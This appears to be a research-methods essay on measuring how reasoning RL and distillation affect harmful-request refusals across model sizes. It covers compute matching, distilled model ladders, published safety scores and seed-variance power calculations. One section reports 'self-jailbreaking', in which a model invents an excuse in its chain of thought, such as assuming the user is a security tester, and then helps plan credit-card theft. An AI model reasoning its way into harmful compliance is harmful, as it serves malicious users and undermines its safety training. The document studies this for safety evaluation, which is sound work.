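Training every model with the same settings and number of steps shows what happens when a developer runs one training script across a family. However, researchers may mistake a small RL effect at 1.5B for robust safety when the model hardly trained. The shared settings also have to include details that papers often omit, such as numerical precision. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) raised the estimated performance ceiling of an 8B model from 0.52 to 0.61 just by computing its final layer at higher precision.

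Some algorithms are meant to equalize the signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards problems that gave no signal and draws new ones until the batch is full. In the runs that *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports at 1.5B, 4B and 8B, this meant generating three times as many answers as the model trained on. It also means that small and large models no longer train on the same problems.

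Someone with a fixed budget may want to know which size is safer when each gets the same training compute. But by the $6NT$ count, a 72B model then gets one forty-eighth as many training tokens as a 1.5B model, so a difference in safety could come from size or from length of training. Wilhelm and Kao (2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*) compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B under matched budgets and found that the larger ones generated fewer answers and got fewer updates.

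The total also doesn't show how a run uses its compute. Wilhelm and Kao divide compute into generating answers, updating the model and calculating rewards. In their 3B runs, training reward was highest when updates used about 72% of compute with simple rules assigning the reward, and about 44% with a 7B reward model. They used one model family, few seeds and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, so the percentages may not apply to full training.

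The experimenter can train each model to the **same reward gain**, stopping when its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems has risen by a fixed amount, and then measure how much safety it lost. Some models may never reach the target. By Tan and colleagues' estimates, a target of 10 percentage points would exclude the 3B base model. Raising accuracy from 2% to 12% may also change a model much more than raising it from 50% to 60%. Models that learn slowly need more training steps, which leaves more time for side effects.

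One way around the first problem is to match the share of each model's own possible gain. Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ as

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness of the curve and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. An experimenter could compare the rungs at their own values of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. Finding the ceiling takes long runs, however. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the early part of the curve was unreliable, and three runs of the same recipe still gave ceilings that varied by about ±0.02.

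Experimenters can compare two models at the same KL distance, when their outputs have moved equally far from where they started, and see which has lost more refusals. This comparison doesn't require the small model to become good at mathematics. But experimenters usually measure KL on mathematics answers, which reveals little about how far a model has moved on harmful requests. The unit also matters, because a KL of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over an answer of 500 tokens and 20 over an answer of 2,000. In Zhang and colleagues' tool-use runs, the 14B model's answers became shorter during training and the 7B model's stayed about the same length, so distance per token and distance per answer could give different rankings.

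Using the same KL coefficient at every size doesn't guarantee that the models move equally far during training, because the coefficient only sets the penalty for moving. Changing the coefficient with size, as Cho, Song and colleagues apparently did between 7B and 32B, doesn't guarantee it either.

**Tuning each size separately** shows how the sizes compare when each gets training that suits it, which is closer to what a competent developer would do. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), for example, searches for the best GRPO learning rate for each starting model, including Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, using validation accuracy on mathematics, and then trains three runs at the selected rate. The drawback for a safety experiment is that the best rate for mathematics may also be the one that damages refusals most. If the 32B model ends up with a higher rate than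 the 1.5B model, the interaction could reflect the learning rate rather than the size.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) instead uses one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning at every Qwen3 size, because tuning each size separately would confound comparisons between sizes. No moderate rate was best at every size in its tests, but it kept a single rate after checking that the rate worked acceptably at all of them. Using one rate also seems the better default when training several sizes with the same reinforcement learning.

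Pretraining researchers can often avoid a separate learning-rate search for each model size by using maximal update parametrization (μP), which adjusts initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that the best rate for a small model then predicts the best rate for a wider one. But *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs still need lower rates, and in the image-classification tests of *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), this prediction failed for a much deeper network. The Qwen2.5 models differ in depth as well as width and already have trained weights. None of these tests involved RL, so μP can't yet replace a learning-rate search for RL on these models.

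A single set of runs can cover the first four comparisons. The experimenter trains every model size with the same settings and a constant learning rate, saves checkpoints often, and measures harmful compliance at each one. The experimenter can then plot compliance against steps, compute, reward gain and KL distance, and check whether the larger model changes more on all four. With a constant rate, a checkpoint from the middle of a run is equivalent to the end of a shorter run, which is not true if the rate declines on a schedule. Small models may need extra steps to reach the same reward gain, but not necessarily extra data. Tan and colleagues repeated a set of problems up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

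### What to log at every rung

Most of these quantities are cheap to record during training and expensive or impossible to reconstruct later.

- **Pass rates.** Before training, estimate the pass rate of each rung on a sample of the training problems. During training, test on held-out problems at regular intervals. Khatri and colleagues used 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, every 100 steps.
- **Groups without a signal.** Count all-wrong and all-correct groups separately, since they call for easier and harder problems respectively. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong groups and relative performance across checkpoints. Both depend on accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the failed groups held the models back.
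- **Tokens and compute.** Wilhelm and Kao recommend reporting the operations for generation, updates and rewards separately, along with the total.
- **Answer length.** Include the share of answers that hit the token limit. An unfinished answer normally counts as wrong, so the same limit lowers the pass rate more for a model that writes at length.
- **Distance from the start.** Measure KL per token and per answer, both on mathematics problems and on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests.
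- **Optimization.** Record the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the share of tokens affected by clipping. These help distinguish a model that received no signal from one that received a signal and became unstable.
- **The run itself.** Keep the full configuration, the order of the problems, the software versions, the numerical precision and the training seed with the saved checkpoints.

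## Using distilled models in place of reinforcement-learned ones

Training several model sizes with this much care is expensive, and many safety researchers instead download a set of distilled models, which learned to reason by imitation. A common choice is the six models that DeepSeek-AI released alongside DeepSeek-R1. They are free and range from 1.5B to 70B parameters, and even the smallest writes long chains of thought, which RL often fails to teach a small model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled 1.5B model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. The 1.5B model that Zeng and colleagues trained with RL scored 4.2%, although it started from a different Qwen2.5 model.

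None of the six distilled models was itself trained with reasoning RL, so using them to study RL means assuming that distillation and RL affect safety in the same way.

### How DeepSeek-AI made the ladder

DeepSeek-AI first collected about 805,000 training examples. Roughly 600,000 are worked solutions, mostly to mathematics and programming problems. A checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1, saved after its first round of RL, wrote several solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-AI kept the correct ones, except those whose chains of thought mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and come largely from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model.

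The checkpoint that generated the solutions had not yet been through the second round of RL, which included the safety reward. Even a student model that copied this checkpoint perfectly would therefore lack part of the finished DeepSeek-R1's safety training.

DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned each student on all the examples two or three times, in batches of 64, which comes to between 25,000 and 38,000 updates. It did no RL afterward. The starting models and learning rates were as follows.

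| Distilled model | Starting model | Kind of start | Initial learning rate | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics-specialized base | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics-specialized base | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.5 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.4 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 69.7 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.6 |
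| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.0 |

These distilled models are poorly suited to studying the effect of size, even on imitation. They come from two families and three kinds of starting model, and within each family the learning rate falls as size rises. Only the 70B model had been through a developer's safety tuning before distillation. Among the Qwen models, the 1.5B and 7B started from math models and the 14B and 32B from general ones, so comparing the 7B with the 14B confounds size with specialization in mathematics.

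### How imitation differs from RL

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solution $y$ to a problem $x$ minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $y_t$ the teacher's token at position $t$. This raises the probability of every token in the solution, including tokens that the student would almost never have written. In RL the student writes its own answers, and the reward can only strengthen something that appears in them.

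There is an exact version of this for an idealized case. If the KL penalty ties a model to its starting point $\pi_0$ with coefficient $\beta$, the best possible policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two correct answers have the same reward, so their relative odds do not change. A model that wrote 99 short correct solutions for every long one would still do so after training, while its wrong answers became rarer. Real runs depart from this, because they stop early, sample only a few answers and often drop or loosen the KL penalty. But the tendency is to reweight what the student already does.

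Suppose a habit appears in one of every 10,000 answers that the student writes. An RL step with 128 problems and 16 answers each has about an 18% chance of containing the habit at least once, and the habit then spreads only if it goes along with correct answers. If the teacher has the same habit in every solution, distillation trains the student on it hundreds of thousands of times.

The two methods also tend to change a model by different amounts. DeepSeek-AI used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for RL on Qwen2.5-32B and a rate 30 times higher for distillation into the same model. This fits the finding in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that distillation moved activations much more than RL did.

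Neither formula predicts how a model will respond to harmful requests, which the reasoning problems do not include. Training can affect those responses only through the weights that all tasks share or through the general part of the imitation data.

### When a size trend is really a copying trend

Larger students match their teacher's performance more closely. On AIME 2024, the checkpoint that wrote the solutions scored 74.0% and the 32B student scored 72.6%, while the 1.5B student scored less than half as high. If students copy the teacher's handling of harmful requests just as unevenly, safety behavior can vary with size across the distilled models even if size has no effect of its own.

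Whether larger distilled models appear more or less safe than smaller ones depends on the teacher. Suppose a small model and a large one both refuse 20% of harmful requests, and their teacher refuses 80%. After distillation, the small student behaves like the teacher on half of the requests and the large student on 90% of them. The small one then refuses 50% and the large one 74%, so the larger model appears safer. If both students instead start at 90% and the teacher refuses only 10%, the same copying rates leave the small student at 50% and the large one at 18%, so the larger model appears less safe.

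Factors other than size also affect copying. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned two models on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning. Average safety on AttaQ, a benchmark of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.39 for DeepSeek-AI's distilled 7B model and by 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the distilled model because DeepSeek-R1 wrote it, and they show that its text was already more predictable to that model than to Granite. Granite also had less room to improve because it started from a higher score, but it finished below the distilled model, so its higher starting score can't explain the whole difference in gains.

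### Safety scores across the distilled sizes

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest set of measurements. It covers the six distilled models and DeepSeek-R1 on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. Llama-Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, labeled the responses. It had agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 test responses, more than any of the three alternatives. The table gives the percentage of responses classified as safe. In the "greedy" columns, the model always produces its most probable token. In the "sampled" columns, it answers each prompt in a smaller set five times.

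| Model | StrongReject, greedy (310 prompts) | StrongReject, sampled (60 prompts) | WildJailbreak, greedy (250 prompts) | WildJailbreak, sampled (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2 | 24.7 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4 | 35.3 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 8B | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5 | 58.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 70B | 55.3 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
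| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 84.7 | 93.7 | 62.8 | 72.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety improves with size within the family. This is roughly true of these seven models, with a few reversals, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size. The big jump on StrongReject comes at the last row, DeepSeek-R1, which is the only one of the seven that had RL with a safety reward. It should not count as the largest model in a distilled series.

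Among the Qwen models, pairs distilled from the same kind of starting model give mixed evidence about the effect of size. From 1.5B to 7B, the StrongReject score rises by 17 points with greedy decoding, but the WildJailbreak score changes by only about one point in either direction. From 14B to 32B, StrongReject rises by 7.7 points with greedy decoding and 0.7 with sampling, while WildJailbreak rises by 2.4 with greedy decoding and falls by 6.4 with sampling. The 14B model's StrongReject score differs by 15 points between the greedy and sampled results, so the prompts and the decoding method matter at least as much as the increase from 14B to 32B.

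These scores also don't measure harmful compliance as a refusal study would define it, because Jiang and colleagues set out to judge the reasoning and the answer together. When they judged them separately, 22.4% of the StrongReject responses had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. About 57% of the chains of thought were unsafe, compared with about 37% of the answers. A model that discusses how to carry out a crime and then refuses can therefore lower its rung's score.

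Jiang and colleagues compared a distilled model with its actual starting model at only one size, 70B. They used the safety classifier to help select 350 pairs of responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its distilled version, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the safer one. GPT-4o preferred the original model in 45.7% of the pairs and the distilled one in 32.3%. Distillation probably made this model less safe, but preferences on selected pairs do not measure how much its rate of harmful compliance rose.

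### Before and after imitation at one size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that missing rate at 32B in *Safety Tax*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails. A moderation model judged 16.70% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers harmful, compared with 60.40% of s1.1-32B's. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.8% to 63.4%.

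The paper describes this as the effect of "reasoning training", which a reader could easily take to include RL. But s1.1-32B was fine-tuned to imitate only about 1,000 worked solutions. The 43.7-point rise is good evidence that imitation can badly damage refusals in an instruction-tuned model, but it is not an estimate of the effect of RL.

Huang and colleagues tested two more 32B reasoning models. DeepSeek-AI's distilled 32B scored 50.70%, and LIMO, another model fine-tuned on worked solutions, scored 29.50%. Huang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point of all three models, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists the base model Qwen2.5-32B as the starting point of the distilled one, so the rise from 16.70% to 50.70% does not compare the same model before and after distillation. Jia and colleagues have a similar problem at 7B. On questions about deception, DeepSeek-AI's distilled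 model scored 0.35 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91, but the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction tuning, so some of that gap may have existed before distillation.

The harmful score varies by 31 points across the three 32B reasoning models. The greedy StrongReject score differs by about as much between the distilled Qwen 1.5B and 32B. The tests and judges differ, so the match is a coincidence, but it suggests that the choice of demonstrations can matter as much as a twentyfold increase in parameters.

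Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how directly imitation can shape the way a model treats harmful requests. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with short, direct refusals, and the harmful score fell to 0.80%, though average reasoning accuracy fell to 32.5%. With 1,000 examples of long safety reasoning from the SafeChain dataset, the harmful score fell only to 30.80% and accuracy to 56.3%. Both runs used the same model and number of examples, so the different results came from the content of the demonstrations.

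### Self-jailbreaking and its two RL models

In a self-jailbreak, a model comes up with an excuse in its own chain of thought for answering a harmful request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) gives the example of a request for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model reasons that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggests this, and then helps.

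Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models from 0.6B to 32B on 313 StrongReject prompts, with 500 tokens of reasoning, and judged only the final answers. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the prompts, and their non-reasoning counterparts to under 5%. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a self-jailbreak. Yong and Bach report that the behavior appears across training methods, including RL alone, but the models they list don't support the claim about RL alone very well.

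| Training | Models |
|---|---|
| Imitation | s1.1 at 7B, 14B and 32B; DeepSeek-AI's distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B |
| Imitation and RL | Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) |
| RL, according to the paper | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B; UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
| Unknown | rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B |

Nemotron's RL started from DeepSeek-AI's distilled 1.5B model, according to a footnote. Comparing it with a non-reasoning model therefore measures the combined effect of distillation and RL, and distillation alone might account for the whole change. The case for RL thus rests on UniReason, a single model at one size. Yong and Bach say only that it started from Qwen3, and the released Qwen3-14B is itself distilled, so UniReason may also have started from a distilled model.

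Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for phrases that often occur in self-jailbreaks, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. Learning to reason about science problems and puzzles apparently made the model more compliant without any examples of self-jailbreaking, so students may not simply copy the teacher's treatment of harmful requests. RL on mathematics might have the same effect, so weak evidence for an effect of RL does not justify assuming that RL is harmless.

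The more detailed analysis also used an imitation-trained model, s1.1-7B. When a self-jailbreaking sentence appeared, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite it until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's activations toward compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. The reasoning models they tested still labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongReject prompts as unsafe when asked, so the model could still identify harmful requests. Adding just 50 safety examples to the fine-tuning data cut s1.1-7B's rate of harmful answers from 80.2% to 4.9%.

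### What a distilled ladder can answer

Distilled models work well for studying models that reason at length, as long as the answer does not depend on how they learned to do it. For example, Jiang and colleagues forced DeepSeek-AI's models to skip their reasoning and found that this made them safer than any other setting they tried. Each model's weights were the same in every condition, so the comparison is sound at each size, whatever the starting model was.

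| Question | Does a distilled ladder answer it? |
|---|---|
| How often do these released models comply with harmful requests? | Yes |
| Does skipping or prolonging the reasoning change a model's answer? | Yes, for the distilled models |
| Can a safety classifier cope with long chains of thought? | Yes, for text of this style |
| Does a given repair restore refusals? | Yes, for damage caused by imitation |
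| Does imitation harm larger students more? | Only if all rungs share one kind of start and the researcher also measures the starting models |
| Does reasoning RL weaken refusals? | No |
| Does the effect of reasoning RL depend on size? | No |
| Would a habit seen in the chain of thought have emerged from a correctness reward? | No, because the student may have copied it |

The s1.1 models are a better choice than DeepSeek-AI's for the question about larger students. All three s1.1 models are built on Qwen2.5-Instruct models and were trained on the same small dataset.

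### Training one or two rungs both ways

A bridging check tests whether distilled models of several sizes can stand in for RL-trained ones. The experimenter trains one copy of a starting checkpoint with RL and another on a stronger model's correct solutions to the same problems, and measures compliance with harmful requests before and after training. Cho, Song and colleagues made the same comparison between imitation and RL in their safety experiment.

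Let $B_N$ be the rise in harmful compliance from imitation minus the rise from RL at size $N$. For a small rung $S$ and a large rung $L$,

$$\text{interaction}_{\text{imitation}} - \text{interaction}_{\text{RL}} = B_L - B_S$$

Checking a distilled model against an RL-trained one at a single size can therefore show that its level of harmful compliance is wrong, but testing the size trend requires checks at two sizes. Suppose imitation raises harmful compliance by 30 points at 1.5B and 42 points at 14B, while RL raises it by 4 and 5. The increase would then grow by 12 points between the two sizes in the distilled models, but by only 1 point under RL. If imitation had instead added 30 and 31 points, the distilled models would still greatly overstate the damage from RL, but their size trend would be right. The two sizes should be near the ends of the range, though the check could still miss a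 trend that bends in between.

Imitation usually improves mathematics scores faster than RL, so the experimenter should compare the two copies at the same reward gain as well as at the end of training. A third copy, fine-tuned on the starting model's own correct answers, would help explain any difference. If this copy keeps its refusals while the distilled copy loses them, the teacher's text is the likely cause. If both lose them, fine-tuning is the more likely cause.

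Jia and colleagues compared imitation and RL by training the same model, DeepSeek-AI's distilled 7B, on STAR-1 with each method. Both methods improved safety. RL also improved mathematics, which imitation left about the same. However, they rewarded safe responses, so the result does not carry over to RL that rewards only correct answers.

DeepSeek-AI trained a more closely matched pair from Qwen2.5-32B, one by distillation and the other with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science. The RL model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports only capability scores for this comparison.

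A rough version of the check requires no training. Zeng and colleagues' public RL models include ones that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which are also the starting models for three of DeepSeek-AI's distilled models. A researcher could run the same harmful-request test on the three starting models and both sets of descendants. The two kinds of training are far from matched in strength, since the distilled 14B and 32B models score far higher on AIME 2024 than the RL-trained ones, and DeepSeek-AI's data included general conversation as well as reasoning. The starting models are also base models, so they have little safety training to lose. Even so, if the test results changed with model size in opposite directions in the two sets, that would be reason enough not to use the distilled models as a substitute.

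## How many training runs are needed

A full grid and a bridging check both use only a few trained models. If runs that differ only in their training seed vary as much as the effect under study, one run per size isn't enough to tell whether reasoning RL affects small and large models differently.

### Three sources of chance variation

Suppose a 7B model complies with 20% of 300 harmful requests after reasoning RL. A different training seed would have changed the order of the problems and the answers sampled during training, and so the weights. If the recipe uses LoRA, the seed can also set the starting values of the added matrices, as in *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents built on Qwen3-8B. A different evaluation seed would have changed only the answers to the 300 requests. A different set of 300 requests might have been harder or easier to refuse.

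*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits evaluation noise into two parts, one from sampling answers and one from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total, but they are reduced in different ways. If a model complies with each request 20% of the time, sampling ten answers per request makes its score much more precise. If it always complies with 60 of 300 requests and always refuses the rest, only adding more requests would make the score more precise.

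With $R$ training runs, $P$ prompts and $K$ answers from each run to each prompt, the variance of the average compliance rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{RPK}$$

The usual error bar on a safety score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/P}$ for a compliance rate $p$ on $P$ prompts, covers only the prompt and sampling terms. It is computed from one trained model, so it leaves out variation between training runs. At 20% compliance, it is 2.3 percentage points with 300 prompts and 0.7 with 3,000. If the standard deviation between training runs is 3 points, the total uncertainty is 3.8 points with 300 prompts and still 3.1 with 3,000.

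Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36B Qwen model to reason in Greek, then repeated the run with two more seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The conventional error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, but changing only the seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Decoding was greedy and the questions stayed the same, so the difference came from training.

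### Evaluation seeds on small tests

Variation from the evaluation seed is the easiest to measure because changing the seed requires no training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluates nine reasoning models of 1.5B and 7B with 20 seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems.

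The top of that range is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds rather than a standard deviation. With one independent answer to each of 30 questions, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points. Even so, 4 or 5 points is enough to obscure many published improvements. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains of several 1.5B models over DeepSeek-AI's distilled 1.5B were within the distilled model's spread across seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small.

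In the same study, accuracy on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points when identical weights ran on five computing clusters. Evaluations before and after RL should therefore use the same hardware, software and decoding settings.

Safety tests usually have more prompts, so their scores vary less between evaluation seeds. With one answer to each of the 313 StrongReject prompts, evaluation seeds contribute a standard deviation of at most 2.8 points, and ten answers to each prompt reduce that limit to 0.9. Using the same prompts for every model also removes much of the noise from prompt choice, because a request that is easy to refuse before training is usually easy to refuse afterward.

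### How much repeated RL runs differ

Accuracy looks fairly repeatable across reasoning RL runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon et al., 2026) trains models to solve programming problems under three versions of a reward, with three seeds per version at both 7B and 32B. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, using five seeds per method. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) repeats GRPO three times at 1.5B and 7B, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical runs of an 8B coding agent.

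| Source | Model size | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | 3 per reward | about 0.7–1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | 3 per reward | 0.5 or less |
| Ma and colleagues | 3B | 5 per method | 0.8 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B | 3 | 0.46 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7B | 3 | 0.44 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 8B | 3 | 0.8–1.0 |

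Most of these figures are averages over several tests, and scores on single tests vary more. In the search experiments, the standard deviation for the RL methods was 0.6 or 0.7 points on a test with over 11,000 questions and up to 2.8 points on one with 125. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the average scores of three GRPO runs over six mathematics tests ranged from 49.5% to 50.2%, while their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%.

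Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to the seed. If this holds generally, a study of several sizes would need more repeats for the smaller models. But their 7B model was a Qwen2.5 base model that they had fine-tuned, and their 32B model was Meta's CWM, so the two differ in more than size. *The Illusion of Diversity* found that GRPO runs varied equally at 1.5B and 7B. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three Greek runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

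These figures are all for accuracy, which the reward pushes up in every run. Behavior that the reward doesn't constrain may well vary more. Under the strictest reward in the programming study, the share of 32B answers to hard problems that gave a wrong result or crashed had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, partly because there were only 123 hard problems. In the Greek experiment, the share of answers without the requested final line was 3%, 10% and 41% for the three models, though all three almost always reasoned in Greek. A pilot that measures accuracy therefore can't show how many seeds a refusal study needs.

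### Seed variation in safety scores

No published study seems to have measured how much harmful compliance varies between models trained with the same reasoning-RL recipe but different random seeds. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, harmful compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. Randomness in the sampled answers can explain only part of this, so the training seed probably contributed over 3 points. Typical variation is presumably smaller, because this was the worst case.

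Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran a much larger experiment on 1B models. They used three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and applied the same safety training to each run with two seeds, which gave 150 models. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) worked, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%.

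A single model typically missed the average for its dataset by 3.44 points. Dividing that error in the same proportions gives a standard deviation of about 2 points for the safety-training seed and 2.7 for the pretraining run. These figures are rough because the percentages have wide confidence intervals. The safety training also included no RL, and its seed changed only the order of the examples, whereas RL adds randomness through the answers the model samples during training.

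More RL seeds can't reduce the uncertainty from variation between pretraining runs, because a family like Qwen2.5 has only one pretraining run at each size. If the standard deviation of 2.7 points also applied to larger models, the difference in compliance between two starting checkpoints would have a standard error of almost 4 points from pretraining alone. Nobody seems to know how much the pretraining run changes the later effect of RL. Adding a third or fourth model size helps more with this problem than adding seeds, because each size adds another pretraining run.

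### The power calculation

*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of harmful compliance between runs, assumed equal in every cell of the grid, and $n$ the number of seeds per cell. The average of each cell has variance $s^2/n$, and the interaction combines four cells, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{n}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

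To detect an interaction of $\Delta$ points at the 5% significance level with 80% power, $\Delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). The number of seeds per cell is then

$$n\ \ge\ \left(\frac{2.8\times 2s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Based on the safety evidence, 3 points is a reasonable guess for $s$. With three seeds per cell, the standard error is then about 3.5 points, so a study is likely to detect an interaction only if it is near 10 points or larger. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12 seeds per cell. With three seeds, a true 5-point interaction would have about a 30% chance of producing a significant result, and the estimate would have to reach 6.8 points to be significant, which overstates the true effect.

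This version assumes that all four cells vary with the seed, which is true if the experimenter fine-tunes the starting models with several seeds, or compares runs with a correct reward to control runs with a random one. But if every run at a given size starts from the same released checkpoint, the cells before RL don't vary. Only the two cells after RL add variance, so the standard error falls to $\sqrt2\,s/\sqrt n$, and six seeds per size are enough to detect a 5-point interaction.

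The table gives the smallest interaction, in percentage points, that each design can detect with 80% power. The figures assume enough prompts and sampled answers to make evaluation noise negligible.

| Standard deviation between runs | Released start, 3 seeds | Released start, 12 seeds | All cells vary, 3 seeds | All cells vary, 12 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
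| 3 points | 6.9 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 points | 11.4 | 5.7 | 16.2 | 8.1 |

Three repeats, as in Tan and colleagues' grid, are enough for accuracy if $s$ is 1 point or less, but they could easily miss a substantial difference in refusals.

These figures use a normal approximation, which treats $s$ as known. An experimenter who estimates $s$ from a few runs should use the $t$ distribution instead, and needs more runs to detect the same effect. With released starting checkpoints and three seeds at each of two sizes, the smallest detectable interaction rises from about 7 points to about 9. The approximation also fails if a recipe usually gives similar results but occasionally collapses, which seems to be the pattern in the three Greek runs. Papers should therefore report every run's score as well as the standard deviation.

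### Spending a fixed budget

Large runs cost far more than small ones. In the programming study of Zheng and colleagues, one 7B run took about 600 GPU-hours and one 32B run about 11,300. Equal numbers of seeds at every size are therefore poor value. To minimize the error of a comparison between a small size $S$ and a large size $L$ from released checkpoints, the experimenter should choose

$$\frac{n_S}{n_L}=\frac{s_S}{s_L}\sqrt{\frac{c_L}{c_S}}$$

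where $c$ is the cost of a run. At those prices, with equal variation at both sizes, the formula gives about four small runs for each large one. Starting from three runs at each size, ten more 7B runs would add 17% to the cost and lower the standard error of the interaction from $0.82s$ to $0.64s$. Further small runs would soon stop helping, because three large runs alone contribute $0.58s$.

Sharing seeds can make the comparison more precise without extra runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares GRPO with a variant, VEPO, using the same three seeds for both. At 1.5B, VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than GRPO, and these differences varied much less than the scores themselves. But the runs in each pair used the same model size, and a 1.5B and a 32B model may respond so differently to the same problems that sharing seeds adds little precision.

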